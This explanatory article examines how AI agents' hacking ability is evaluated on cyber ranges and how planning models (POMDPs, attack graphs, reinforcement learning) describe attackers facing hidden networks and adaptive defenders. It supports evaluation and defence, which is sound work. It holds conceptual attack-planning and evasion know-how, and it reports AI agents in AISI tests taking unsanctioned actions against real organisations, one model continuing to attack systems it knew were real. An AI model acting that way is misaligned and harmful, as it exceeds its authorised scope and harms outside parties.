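# Measuring an AI system's cyberattack ability against defenders that adapt and are only partly observed

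## Why does an AI attacker's score depend on the defender?

A cyberattack evaluation measures how well an AI system can break into a computer network. Government institutes, AI developers and specialist firms run these evaluations on AI agents, which are large language models connected to tools so that they can issue commands, read the output and choose their next step without human help. The result is usually a success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent reached its goal. This rate depends on the defender as well as the agent, so the same agent with the same tools can get a very different score when the defender changes.

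### Penetration tests and the stages of an intrusion

Long before AI could help, organisations ran penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on their own networks to find weaknesses. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, a 2008 handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides the work into four phases: planning, discovery, attack and reporting. In planning, the testers agree rules and goals with management before any testing begins. Discovery and attack then alternate, because the testers can see new parts of the network from each machine they get into.

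An intrusion happens in stages. The attacker first looks for services, which are programs on the network that answer requests from other machines, such as a web server or a login page. A service with a flaw or a weak password may give the attacker a foothold, which is control of one machine, often with few rights. From there the attacker tries to gain more rights (privilege escalation) and take control of other machines (lateral movement). *Credential Access (TA0006)*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines both terms. The last stage is reaching the objective, such as a set of research files or the controls of a factory.

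Security teams use a finer division, found in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 attacker goals for company networks. In April 2026, MITRE split one earlier goal, "Defense Evasion", into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment", which roughly mean staying unnoticed and disabling the protection. Both goals matter only when something is watching for the attacker or blocking them, so a test on a network with no defences leaves them out, however long and intricate the rest of the attack is.

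### From flag puzzles to cyber ranges

The simplest hacking test for an AI agent is the capture-the-flag puzzle, which comes from human competitions. The organisers hide a short piece of text, the flag, on a server with a known weakness, and players score points by finding the text. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, started with these puzzles because a program can grade them by comparing two strings of text. He wrote that AISI was moving on because a typical puzzle is a handful of machines on a flat network, where every machine can see every other. Such puzzles also have few false trails, require little of the dull exploratory work that takes up much of a real attack, and rarely include good monitoring.

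A cyber range, the larger alternative, is an isolated simulated network on which people practise or measure attacks and defences. AISI builds its ranges from virtual machines, so they can include several operating systems, firewalls between parts of the network, and clues in one place that matter in another. The ranges that Ghanem described in 2025 gave the agent initial access at the start, so their scores did not measure whether it could gain that access itself.

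He also said that the first thing he would want to check was probably a model's ability to avoid getting caught. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reported that AISI's ranges still had no active defenders or defensive tooling when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that it could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

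### Four kinds of opposition

Nothing in an undefended range reacts to an attacker. Like a burglar at an empty holiday house, the attacker can try every way in, make as much noise as it likes and come back tomorrow, so a mistake only wastes time.

Fixed security settings, such as encrypted internal traffic and administrator accounts that work only from one dedicated computer, make a network harder to break into. But they stay the same however many times an attacker tries, so an attacker who fails still learns something that remains true on the next attempt.

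Some defences respond automatically, as a cash machine does when it keeps a card after three wrong PINs. The attacker's actions change the situation, but according to a rule written beforehand, so an attacker who works out the rule can plan around it. The common example on a network is endpoint protection, software on each machine that blocks activity it classes as harmful. A hardened range has stronger settings and automatic protection of this sort, but no person or agent responding. One example is AISI's Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), it ran automated endpoint protection but had no security operations centre (the team that watches a network around the clock) and no human or AI to respond to incidents.

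A live defender is a person or program that monitors the network and acts during the attack. It is adaptive if its choices depend on what it has seen of the attacker, as when a store detective notices a customer behaving oddly, follows him and radios a colleague to stand by the exit. A night guard who walks the same round whatever happens is live but not adaptive. AI agents can now be adaptive defenders too. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers' success fell to between 0 and 55% when AI agents defended the ranges. The policy research organisation RAND has called for tests with active defenders.

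The same staff on the same network can defend differently depending on whether they know they are being tested. NIST separates overt penetration tests, which the organisation's IT staff know about, from covert ones, which senior management approves without telling them. Covert tests cost more and find fewer individual weaknesses, but NIST's handbook rates them the better guide to everyday security because staff who expect no test are not unusually alert. The phrase "with a live defender" in a results table therefore doesn't fully describe a test unless the evaluator also reports how alert the defender was and what it was allowed to do.

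### What each side can see

Neither side has a full view. The attacker does not know which software the machines run, which passwords work or which machine holds the objective, and must probe to find out. It also does not know what the defender has noticed. If a stolen password stops working, the owner may have changed it routinely, or a defender may have spotted the intruder and begun cutting off access. These two explanations call for opposite reactions, but the attacker sees the same error message either way.

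The defender sees traces of activity and has to guess what caused them. An administrator working late and an intruder with that administrator's password can leave identical records, so some alerts point to harmless activity and some attacks raise no alert. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July 2026, during a routine evaluation. Although the team were specialists and the agents under test were on AISI's own systems, the team learned only by investigating that the agents had been taking unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

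Fast scanning shows an attacker the network's layout sooner but leaves more traces. NIST notes that covert testers have to slow down their scans and other actions to avoid detection, and that this is much of the reason covert tests are long and expensive. So a watchful defender can reduce an attacker's success without blocking anything, by making the attacker spend time on caution.

### The quantity to measure

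The number that an evaluator wants is a conditional probability:

P(success | agent, network, defender, budget)

The bar means "given". The agent is the model together with its tools and instructions. The network includes the machines, their settings and the attacker's starting point. The defender is whoever or whatever responds to the attack. The budget is the limit on the attacker's time, money, attempts and tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes). Every test fixes all four, even one on an undefended range, where the defender is "none".

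Penetration testers have long accepted that a test's results depend on its budget. Several definitions in NIST's glossary entry *penetration testing* mention assessors working under specific constraints, and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8* says a test can determine a system's resistance within constraints of time, resources and skills. The 2008 handbook points out that real attackers can take whatever time they need.

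An AI agent's budget can decide its result. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved Zero Energy in every completed run, but they needed different amounts of time and money. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that the median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. A 24-hour limit would have cut off at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successes. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run also used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times AISI's cap of 2.5 million per task in a separate suite of shorter tests. According to the same article, AISI said that lifting this cap would push success rates on the shorter tasks too high for its measure to work, and it warned against reading any single benchmark result as a precise measure of capability.

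A single "capability" score describes the agent but leaves out the network, the defender and the budget. These omissions matter because there is no reason to expect a better agent to be better by the same amount everywhere. For example, suppose one agent succeeds in 90% of attempts on an undefended range and 10% against a security team, while another succeeds in 60% and 30%. The first is more dangerous on an undefended network and the second on a defended one, so a ranking from the undefended range would be wrong for defended networks.

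Real results show something like this unevenness. Irregular, a firm that tests models for AI developers, gave GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol a set of short challenges, each testing a single skill. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the average success rate rose from 94% for the older model to 100% for the newer one on simulated network attacks, and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws. On evasion, the ability to stay hidden, which matters most when a defender is watching, it rose only from 51% to 52%.

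Irregular also found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Less than three months later, AISI reported that the same model had solved a hardened network in every completed run. The two findings need not conflict, because the targets, tools and budgets may all have differed, and "hardened" can describe many different networks.

The official comments on Zero Energy differ for a similar reason. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" in a blog post quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the findings give no evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team. Both comments can be right, because they concern different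 conditions. The agent might do more on the same network with better tools or a larger budget, so the result is a floor for that network, but its success could be lower on a network with a team on duty.

### Capability, propensity and risk

The conditional probability describes capability, meaning what a system can do when someone gives it the task and tries to get its best performance. Evaluators deliberately remove obstacles. For example, AISI tests models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, because a criminal might find a way around those filters.

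Propensity is what a system tends to do when it has a choice, and it can vary among models that are all skilled attackers. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) describes a faulty test set-up that let three of Anthropic's models reach real companies' systems. One model identified the targets as real and kept attacking, one reasoned its way back to the conclusion that it was in a simulation, and one stopped.

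*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) uses the standard division of risk assessment into identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur and estimating the damage. A capability test identifies the hazard but provides only part of the frequency estimate. The rest depends on whether attackers adopt the tool. According to the paper, adoption depends on cost, scale, ease of use and the chance of getting past existing defences. The paper's example is phishing, the use of fake messages to steal passwords. Studies had shown that language models write effective phishing emails, yet the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, perhaps because writing the email was never the hard part.

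That example is out of date, because attackers' use of AI is no longer hypothetical. By December 2026 The Straits Times had carried reports of separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. The distinction still holds, and defences affect both parts of it. They lower the chance that an attack succeeds, and they influence whether an attacker thinks the tool is worth using.

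### Two sources of evidence

Nobody can test every agent on every network against every defender. Researchers fill in the picture from two directions.

Mathematical planning models describe the network, the attacker's options and the defender's habits as probabilities, then compute how an attacker with limited information should act and how often it would succeed. They help isolate causes, because a modeller can make the defender twice as fast, keep the agent and the network the same, and see how the result changes. Their weakness is that the modeller supplies every number. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues make a related complaint about the simulators in which researchers train attack and defence programs by trial and error. They say the programs choose from short lists of abstract actions, on networks of a few dozen machines at most, and that what the programs learn does not transfer to real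 infrastructure.

Tests of real agents can reveal things that a planning model's author would not have thought of. In Zero Energy, a mistake in the router's configuration let the agents reach protected servers without first taking over the outward-facing machines, a step the designers had meant to be necessary. A planning model built from the design documents would not have included that path. But tests are slow and expensive to vary. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and it yields success rates for one network with one form of protection. A planning model can cover a range of defender speeds with some computing time, which helps a tester decide which few defenders are worth building.

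## How can an attack on a hidden network be written as a planning problem?

A planning problem consists of a starting situation, a goal and a list of actions, each with conditions that must hold beforehand and effects that follow. Once an attack is written this way, a computer can search for the sequence of actions that reaches the goal with the least effort. In early versions, the attacker had a complete and accurate map of the network. In later versions, the attacker doesn't have this map and must also decide how much effort to put into learning about the network.

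### Attack graphs and known networks

An attack graph is a diagram of the routes an attacker could take through a network. In a simple version, the nodes are situations, such as "the attacker controls the web server", and the edges are exploits, which use a known flaw to gain control of a machine. *Simulated Penetration Testing* (Hoffmann, 2015) traces the idea to work by Phillips and Swiler in 1998. It reports that Core Security, a company that sells penetration-testing software, has used an automatic planner to choose attacks since 2010. In the company's model, an exploit has three conditions: the attacker controls one machine, that machine has a connection to the target, and the target runs exactly the software that contains the flaw. Its effect is that the attacker controls the target too.

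This is classical planning, in which the planner has complete information and every action has a predictable result. Hoffmann points out that with a single target, the company's problem amounts to finding the shortest route on a road map, with machines as towns and exploits as roads. The company also records how often each exploit works, but its model combines that rate with the running time into a single number, which sets the length of the road. The model therefore treats an unreliable exploit as a longer road, when it should treat it as one that may turn out to be closed.

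According to Hoffmann, this model assumes that the attacker knows how the machines connect and what each one runs, that the attacker's actions don't change the connections or the software, and that the attacker never loses control of a machine once gained. Even a penetration tester with the client's full cooperation can't know exactly what each machine runs, because individual users install and update their own programs. Core Security's tool therefore scans the network extensively first, then plans for the configuration that looks most plausible. The scans take time and create a lot of traffic, and because they are imperfect, the plan may still be based on a wrong guess.

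### Planning with a hidden state

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a model of acting step by step when the true situation is hidden. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the chosen action. A POMDP has these parts:

- S, the set of possible states. For a network, one state says what software every machine runs and which machines the attacker controls.
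- A, the set of actions, such as scans, exploits and giving up.
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a turns state s into state s′.
- O, the set of possible observations, and Z(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′.
- r(s, a, s′), the reward, which is positive for a gain and negative for a cost.
- b₀, the initial belief, which gives a probability to each state before the attack starts.
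- γ, the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The attacker never sees the state, only observations, and so keeps a belief b, which is a probability for every state. After taking action a and observing o, the attacker updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) ∝ Z(s′, a, o) Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

The sum adjusts the old belief for whatever the action may have changed. Z then gives more weight to states that make the observation likely. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the attacker scales the results to add up to 1.

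*Penetration Testing == POMDP Solving?* (Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann, 2013; first presented at a workshop in 2011) works through an example with one target machine. The machine has eight possible configurations, each with probability 1/8. Four use one operating system and four use another. A scan that identifies the operating system rules out four configurations and raises the probability of each of the others to 1/4. If the attacker instead tries an exploit that works on only one of the eight, and it succeeds, the attacker knows the configuration for certain. If it fails, the probability of each of the other seven rises to 1/7, so the attacker still learns something about the machine, but less than the scan would have revealed.

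When an exploit is unreliable, a failed attempt is weaker evidence that the machine is not vulnerable. Suppose the attacker thinks a machine is vulnerable with probability 0.5, and the exploit works nine times in ten on vulnerable machines and never on others. After one failure, the probability that the machine is vulnerable falls to (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1), or about 9%, so a second try may still be worthwhile. T also matters if someone may repair the machine between steps, because the attacker's belief that it is vulnerable then weakens even while the attacker does nothing. The rate depends on the decay factor, which is the chance per time step that the defender changes something the attacker knows.

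A policy π is a rule that gives an action for every belief. Its value is the total discounted reward that it brings on average:

V^π(b₀) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ | b₀, π ]

The best possible value satisfies an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V\*(b) = maxₐ [ ρ(b, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | b, a) V\*(b′) ]

Here ρ(b, a) is the average immediate reward of action a under belief b, and b′ is the belief after observing o. The equation can be used to measure the value of information. A scan has a negative immediate reward because it carries a penalty and captures nothing. All its value comes from the second term, because the information it provides lets the attacker make better choices afterwards.

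The discount factor is partly a convenience. Sarraute and colleagues used γ = 0.95 because it made their software faster. In one case, the computation took 18 seconds with 0.95 and 280 seconds with 0.99. But with γ = 0.95, a reward ten steps away counts for only about 60% of its full value, which is hard to justify for an intrusion that lasts a few hours. Hoffmann considers discounting unnatural for penetration tests. It is also unnecessary, because the number of machines to capture is limited and every action reduces the total reward, so the total stays finite without discounting.

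### Scans as part of the attack

Earlier work at Core Security had treated each exploit's result as random, with a given probability of success. In the workshop paper's POMDP, the target's configuration determines the result, and the attacker is unsure only because that configuration is hidden. Repeating a failed exploit on the same target is therefore pointless, and one exploit's failure can be evidence about whether another would work.

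*POMDPs Make Better Hackers* (Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann, 2012) gives an example in which one exploit's failure is evidence about another. An attacker has two exploits for one machine, and a single protection setting blocks both when it is on. Thirty days have passed since the last test, and a simple model of software updates gives a more than 70% chance that the setting is now on. Capturing the machine adds 100 to the attacker's score and each action subtracts 10. After a scan shows that the first exploit's target program is present, the second exploit has about a 20% chance of working, so its expected value is 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10. But if the first exploit has already failed, the protection is probably on, the second exploit's chance drops to about 5%, and its expected value is −5. The best policy is then to give up on this machine. A planner that gave each exploit a separate, fixed probability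 would try the second exploit anyway, for an expected loss of 5.

The attacker uses the same reasoning to choose which scans to run. In a small case from the workshop paper, the attacker has four exploits against different programs and operating systems. The best policy first checks whether one particular service is reachable, because the two most promising exploits both need it. If it is, the attacker launches whichever of the two is more likely to work without identifying the operating system, because one system is so much more common than the others that confirming it isn't worthwhile. This seems much closer to what a competent human tester does than scanning everything first.

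Both papers represent the risk of detection as an extra penalty that each action can carry, not as an event that can happen during the attack. The 2012 paper sets this penalty to zero in its running example. The penalty can make an attacker more cautious or lead it to stop, but it never takes away a machine that the attacker holds.

### Why exact solutions do not scale

If each machine has C possible configurations, a network of M machines has about C^M states. In the workshop paper's simplest experiments, each machine multiplied the number of states by about three. Eight machines produced 6,562 states and a 71-megabyte file, and the solver, the program that computes the policy, ran out of memory just reading it. A belief also assigns a probability to every state, so the planner has to find good actions throughout a continuous space of beliefs with thousands of dimensions. SARSOP, the solver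 that Sarraute and colleagues used, already approximates by working from a selection of beliefs.

Their 2012 answer was to solve POMDPs for single machines only and combine the results, in four levels:

1. Split the network wherever an attacker must pass through one particular subnetwork (a group of machines that can all reach one another) to get any further.
2. Within each part, compare the possible paths to each valuable subnetwork and keep the best.
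3. Within each subnetwork, choose which machine to attack first. Once the attacker is inside, the firewall no longer protects the others.
4. For each machine, solve a small POMDP.

The method starts with the deepest machines in the network and passes their value back to the machines that lead to them. A machine worth little in itself gets a bonus equal to the value of whatever lies behind it, so the small POMDP for that machine reflects its place in the network.

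The simplifications miss some good attacks. For example, if one exploit is very likely to work, the best plan may be to try it on every machine in a subnetwork before trying anything else, but the third level commits to one machine first. The method never overstates what an attack is worth, provided that the single-machine solutions don't either. An attacker can therefore treat the result as a lower bound, but a defender who uses it to estimate risk may think the network is safer than it is.

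The decomposition lost 1.96% of the full solution's value on average and 14.1% in the worst case. With about 100 machines and 100 exploits, it ran in under 37 seconds. Sarraute and colleagues could measure the loss only where the full solution was feasible, which meant six machines at most, so the loss at 100 machines is unknown. At six machines, the average loss had already grown to 4.37%. The experiments showed that the POMDP approach was practical, but not whether it improved on Core Security's existing method of scanning everything and then planning, because the researchers had not yet compared the attacks the two produced.

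### What the models leave out

Hoffmann's 2015 review sorts the possible models by where they put the uncertainty and how freely actions can interact. Classical planning has no uncertainty, while other models put it in the results of actions or, as in a POMDP, in the hidden state. The actions range from simple hops between machines to ones that can undo earlier gains.

Modelling the uncertainty as chance in each action's result gives a Markov decision process, or MDP, which is a POMDP whose state is visible. An MDP is much easier to solve, and its success probabilities can come from statistics that Core Security already keeps. But the attacker in an MDP doesn't learn from failure. If an exploit has a 30% chance of success and the attacker may repeat it, the model gives ten tries a success probability of 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, even on a machine that doesn't have the flaw. Hoffmann prevents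 this repetition by allowing each exploit only once per target, but the attacker still learns nothing about the other exploits when one fails.

The assumption that matters most for measuring attacks against defenders is that the attacker's gains are permanent. Hoffmann defends it as natural because attackers do not usually lose access rights and passwords once they have them, unless someone detects the attack and ends it, which he places outside his models. He says he left the defender out to start with simpler things, and he doubts that an intrusion is much of a game, because it is basically over once the defender notices. That seems too quick, since an intruder and a security team can work on the same network for a long time. But even if detection does end the attack, the risk of being detected changes what a good attacker should do.

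In the 2012 test network, the most valuable machine carried a reward of 9,000, and each exploit or basic scan reduced the total reward by 10. Suppose exactly one of two attacks will work on this machine, each with probability 0.5, and a scan reveals which.

If a failed attack carries no extra penalty, the attacker can try one attack and then, if it fails, the other. Each scan or attack subtracts 10 from the reward of 9,000. The second attack is needed half the time, so the expected value is 9,000 − 10 − 5 = 8,985. Scanning first always takes one scan and one attack, so its value is 9,000 − 20 = 8,980. Attacking without scanning is better by 5 because a failed attack gives the same information as a scan for the same deduction, and half the time the first attack succeeds.

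Now suppose one failure gets the attacker evicted. Attacking without scanning is worth 0.5 × 9,000 − 10 = 4,490. Scanning first is still worth 8,980, twice as much.

| | Attack blind | Scan first |
|---|---|---|
| Failure is free: expected value | 8,985 | 8,980 |
| Failure is free: success rate | 100% | 100% |
| One failure means eviction: expected value | 4,490 | 8,980 |
| One failure means eviction: success rate | 50% | 100% |

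On an undefended range, the careful and careless attackers would therefore have the same success rate, and the careless one would rank slightly higher if the evaluator also counted costs.

Even a defender who rarely catches failed attacks can change the ranking. If a failed attack leads to eviction with probability q, attacking blind is worth 8,985 − 4,495q. This falls below 8,980, the value of scanning first, once q exceeds about 0.1%, or about one failed attack in 900. The example assumes that scanning is safe. If scanning also risks eviction and every failed attack leads to it, scanning first is still better until the scan's risk reaches almost 50%.

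### Learned policies

Reinforcement learning avoids solving the equations. A program acts in a simulator and gradually learns to favour the actions that led to high total rewards. This works without a table of transition probabilities but takes an enormous number of attempts, so the simulator must be fast.

The Network Attack Simulator, now usually called NASim, began as a student thesis. Schwartz (2019), in *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning*, built it because he found no free simulator in which a learning program could practise attacks. It represents a machine as a short list of services and an exploit as a cost and a success probability. This simple model could run at least 17,000 actions a second on a laptop, compared with about four scans a second between two virtual machines. Schwartz treated the attack as a Markov decision process (MDP) whose state is the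 attacker's knowledge of whether each service on each machine is present, absent or unknown. Even so, his test networks of 16 machines and five services allow about 3⁸⁰ (roughly 10³⁸) combinations of knowledge.

After two minutes of training, all three of his learning methods found near-optimal attacks on three such networks. With the same training time on larger networks, performance fell rapidly beyond 18 machines for two of the methods and beyond 33 for the third. A control attacker that chose actions at random captured the targets within 500 steps in 97% of runs on one of the three networks, and in 53% and 40% on the others. Its best score on the easiest network was −49, compared with 16 or 17 for the trained attackers. No defender was watching, so the difference came entirely from the many actions it wasted.

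Schwartz's attackers knew the network's layout from the start and remembered everything they found. In *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability*, Simon, Libin and Mees (2025) removed both advantages. Their simulator, StochNASim, generates a new network of five to eight machines for every attempt. The attacker observes only the result of its latest action, and an absent service looks the same as one it hasn't checked. Its goal is full control of two sensitive machines.

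One study compared five versions of PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, that differed in their memory. The first had no memory, the second received a fixed number of its most recent observations, and the third kept a running record of everything discovered so far. The other two used neural networks that learn what to remember: an LSTM, which compresses the past into a summary, and Transformer-XL, which can access earlier observations directly. Each version's settings were tuned over the same number of trials, 250.

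The notebook version earned the highest reward and reached its best performance after about 1 million training steps, compared with 2 million for Transformer-XL and 4 million for the rest. Without memory, the attacker still finished but needed far more actions. The LSTM version took almost twice as many actions as the best version.

The notebook version, the recent-observations version and Transformer-XL all finished in 15 to 20 actions on average, but they behaved very differently. The notebook version scanned and then picked a suitable exploit. Transformer-XL appeared to have learned no scanning and tried exploits one after another until something worked. Like the blind attacker in the example above, it did nearly as well because failures brought only a small penalty and had no other consequence. Having only four different exploits to try on each machine also helped.

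Simon and colleagues tested whether a policy carries over to networks it hasn't seen. A notebook version trained on four fixed networks averaged a reward of 195 on them but failed badly on 100 new ones. The same version trained on constantly changing networks averaged 167 on both training and new networks. With only four networks, the attacker could memorise a sequence of moves for each and never had to learn how to use information. This is good evidence that a fixed test range can overstate ability, but weaker evidence that a policy transfers to real networks, because the same generator, with its two operating systems and two services, produced all the new ones. Most versions did best on networks of exactly seven machines, probably because the generator always put the seventh in a predictable place.

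A notebook also suits a network that doesn't change, because it keeps every discovery for the rest of the attempt. If a defender closed a service halfway through, the notebook would still list it as open. Simon and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and expect hand-built records to become brittle on networks that change.

Agents built on language models keep their notes as text. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing*, a 2025 paper, argues that these agents can ignore notes that are no longer true, for instance after a failed attack has locked an account, whereas a rule-based program would need an explicit instruction to delete them. But such notes usually contain no probabilities, so an evaluator can't easily tell whether a risky move was a good bet or a mistake.

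### Where the numbers come from

The structure of these models is well understood. Most of the numbers in them are assumptions.

| Input | Sarraute and colleagues, 2012 | Schwartz | Simon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a suitable exploit works | Certain | 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 by default | 0.9 |
| Cost of a scan | 10 or 50 | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of an exploit | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| Value of a main target | 9,000 or 5,000 | 10 | 100 |
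| Starting uncertainty | Assumed rate of software updates | Random network generator | Random network generator |

Schwartz derived his success probabilities from a public scoring system that rates how complicated a flaw is to exploit, but the conversion of those ratings into 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 is a convention he took from earlier work. His text pairs the lowest probability with the least complicated flaws, which looks like a mistake. Simon and colleagues chose a success probability of 0.9 because real exploits sometimes fail. Sarraute and colleagues took their exploits from Core Security's database and estimated the rewards and costs from the company's experience, which is better grounded but still a judgement. Their network layout also came from the company. Schwartz reused it because he could find no other published case to copy, and StochNASim's generator follows the same pattern. The three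 studies therefore all rely on one company's idea of a typical network, although they appear independent.

The choice of costs and target value can determine whether an attacker should scan before attacking. In the two-attack example, the scan becomes worthwhile when the chance of eviction after a failure exceeds c/(V − c), where V is the value of the target and c the cost of an action. That threshold is 0.1% with Sarraute and colleagues' figures and 11% with Schwartz's, about a hundred times higher, although the network and the defender are the same. With Simon and colleagues' figures, the scan is worthwhile even when failure carries no added penalty, because one scan and one exploit cost 4, while attacking without a scan costs 4.5 on average. Simon and colleagues gave exploits a higher cost partly to reflect the risk of detection. Their attackers' caution therefore depends on the chosen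 costs, and different costs could have led the attackers to learn reckless behavior.

Some of these inputs could be measured, such as how long a scan takes and how often exploits work, which Core Security has recorded. But a person has to decide the penalty for being detected, as the workshop paper acknowledges. The initial belief is even harder to set, because it should describe what a real attacker knows at the start, and attackers differ. Sarraute and colleagues assumed that the attacker had perfect knowledge at the last test and that each machine was then updated independently, so their attacker learns nothing about one machine from finding its neighbour unpatched. In 2015 Hoffmann called the question of how to obtain the initial belief "still wide open".

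He did suggest a way to use fewer invented numbers. The modeller gives the attacker a fixed budget, instead of assigning a value to each target, and computes the highest achievable chance of reaching the goal within that budget. The modeller still has to set costs but no longer needs arbitrary rewards, and an evaluator can compare the resulting probability directly with test results.

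## How can an attacker learn how fast an unknown defender reacts?

In the models described so far, the attacker's information never goes out of date during an attack. Sarraute and colleagues modelled software updates only between penetration tests. Schwartz, Kurniawati and El-Mahassni (2020), in *POMDP + Information-Decay*, modelled changes during the attack. They represented the defender by one number, the decay factor, and compared an attacker that knows this number from the start with one that has to work it out while breaking in.

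### The defender as a single probability

The conference poster *Information Decay + POMDP* states that attacker and defender observe each other only through changes to the network. It therefore divides the defender's actions into analysis, which leaves the network unchanged, and active defence, which alters it. Analysis doesn't affect what the attacker knows until it leads to a change. The decay factor d is the probability that the defender changes a given property in a given time step, so a defender with d = 0.1 takes ten steps on average to change any one property.

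A property can be as small as whether a port (a numbered channel on which a machine accepts connections) is open, or as large as whether the attacker controls a machine. Each of the attacker's actions has an affected set, which contains the properties that the action changes or observes. A property outside this set, with k possible values, behaves as follows in one step:

- It keeps its value with probability 1 − d.
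- It takes each of the other k − 1 values with probability d / (k − 1).

Schwartz and colleagues assume that the defender can't alter a property in the same step in which the attacker is working on it, so properties in the affected set respond only to the attacker's action. All of this changes the POMDP's transition function but not its observations or rewards. D-PenTesting is an attacker that plans with this rule and knows d. When d = 0, it is equivalent to the older kind of attacker, which treats the network as fixed.

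Suppose d = 0.1 and the attacker has just learned a yes/no fact, such as that a port is open. It then spends n steps on other things. The probability that the fact is still right is

½ [1 + (1 − 2d)ⁿ]

After five steps this comes to ½ (1 + 0.8⁵), or 0.66. The chance that the defender has never changed the port is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. The other 0.07 is the chance that the defender has changed it two or four times, returning it to its original state.

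| Steps spent elsewhere | d = 0.05 | d = 0.1 | d = 0.2 | d = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A value of 0.50 means that the attacker would do as well by guessing at random. At d = 0.5, a single unrelated action makes a yes/no fact uninformative. Above 0.5, the word "decay" no longer fits, because an open port is probably closed one step later and probably open again the step after.

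A positive d makes the attacker check things again. An attacker with d = 0 that has found a port closed will treat it as closed for the rest of the attack. If it is certain that a port is open and a later scan finds it closed, it has observed an event it gave probability zero, and updating with Bayes' rule would mean dividing by zero. Even a small d avoids this, because the attacker never stays certain about an untouched property for long.

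### Learning the decay factor during the attack

A penetration tester would not normally know d, so Schwartz and colleagues built a second attacker, LD-PenTesting, which learns it. They used Bayesian reinforcement learning, in which the learner holds probabilities over the unknown rules of its environment and updates them from experience. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, a 2015 survey by Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, describes an old technique that turns this into a planning problem by treating the unknown parameters as part of the hidden state. An attacker already has to guess which software a machine runs, and it can guess the defender's speed in the same way.

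Each hidden state of LD-PenTesting is therefore a pair ⟨s, d⟩, where s describes the network and d is one of a list of possible decay factors. The transition rule becomes

T(⟨s, d⟩, a, ⟨s′, d′⟩) = T_d(s, a, s′) if d′ = d, and 0 otherwise

T_d is D-PenTesting's rule for a given value of d. The attacker can't observe d directly, but learns about it because some observations are more likely with a fast defender than with a slow one.

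Suppose the attacker considers only two possibilities, d = 0.1 and d = 0.4, and gives each a probability of one half. It scans a port, does one unrelated thing, and scans the port again. The scans are always accurate. If the port has changed, Bayes' rule gives

P(d = 0.4 | change) = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.80

The attacker repeats the exercise, and this time the port has stayed the same:

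P(d = 0.4 | change, then no change) = (0.8 × 0.6) / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.73

One change multiplies the odds that the defender is fast by four, while one quiet check cuts them by only a third. After that first change, it takes four quiet checks in a row to bring the weight on d = 0.4 back below one half. A change is also weaker evidence when the scans are further apart. If the attacker had spent five steps elsewhere between its first two scans, a changed port would have raised the weight to only 0.60, because a slow defender would also have had time to act. An attacker that wants to learn the rate quickly has to scan often, and each scan uses a step.

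As with a scan, LD-PenTesting spends a step on learning about d only if the knowledge is likely to help enough later in the attack to justify that step. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues count this as a main advantage of the Bayesian approach, because it puts exploring and exploiting what is already known on the same scale.

The usual drawback is the size of the problem. An attacker that had to learn every transition probability separately would need to keep a count of everything it had seen. According to the survey, a problem with |S| states then has around |S|ᵗ reachable combinations of situation and knowledge after t steps. For one of the two networks that Schwartz and colleagues used, which has 128 states, that comes to about 34 billion after five steps. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) calls such problems infeasible to solve in their full form. The survey recommends reducing the number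 of unknowns, for instance by "tying" parameters together so that evidence about one counts as evidence about the others. The decay factor d is the extreme case of tying, with one unknown for the whole network. If the attacker considers ten possible values of d, the 128 states become 1,280.

### Two simulated attacks

Schwartz and colleagues tried both attackers on two small problems from earlier work, adding a defender to one and hidden information to the other.

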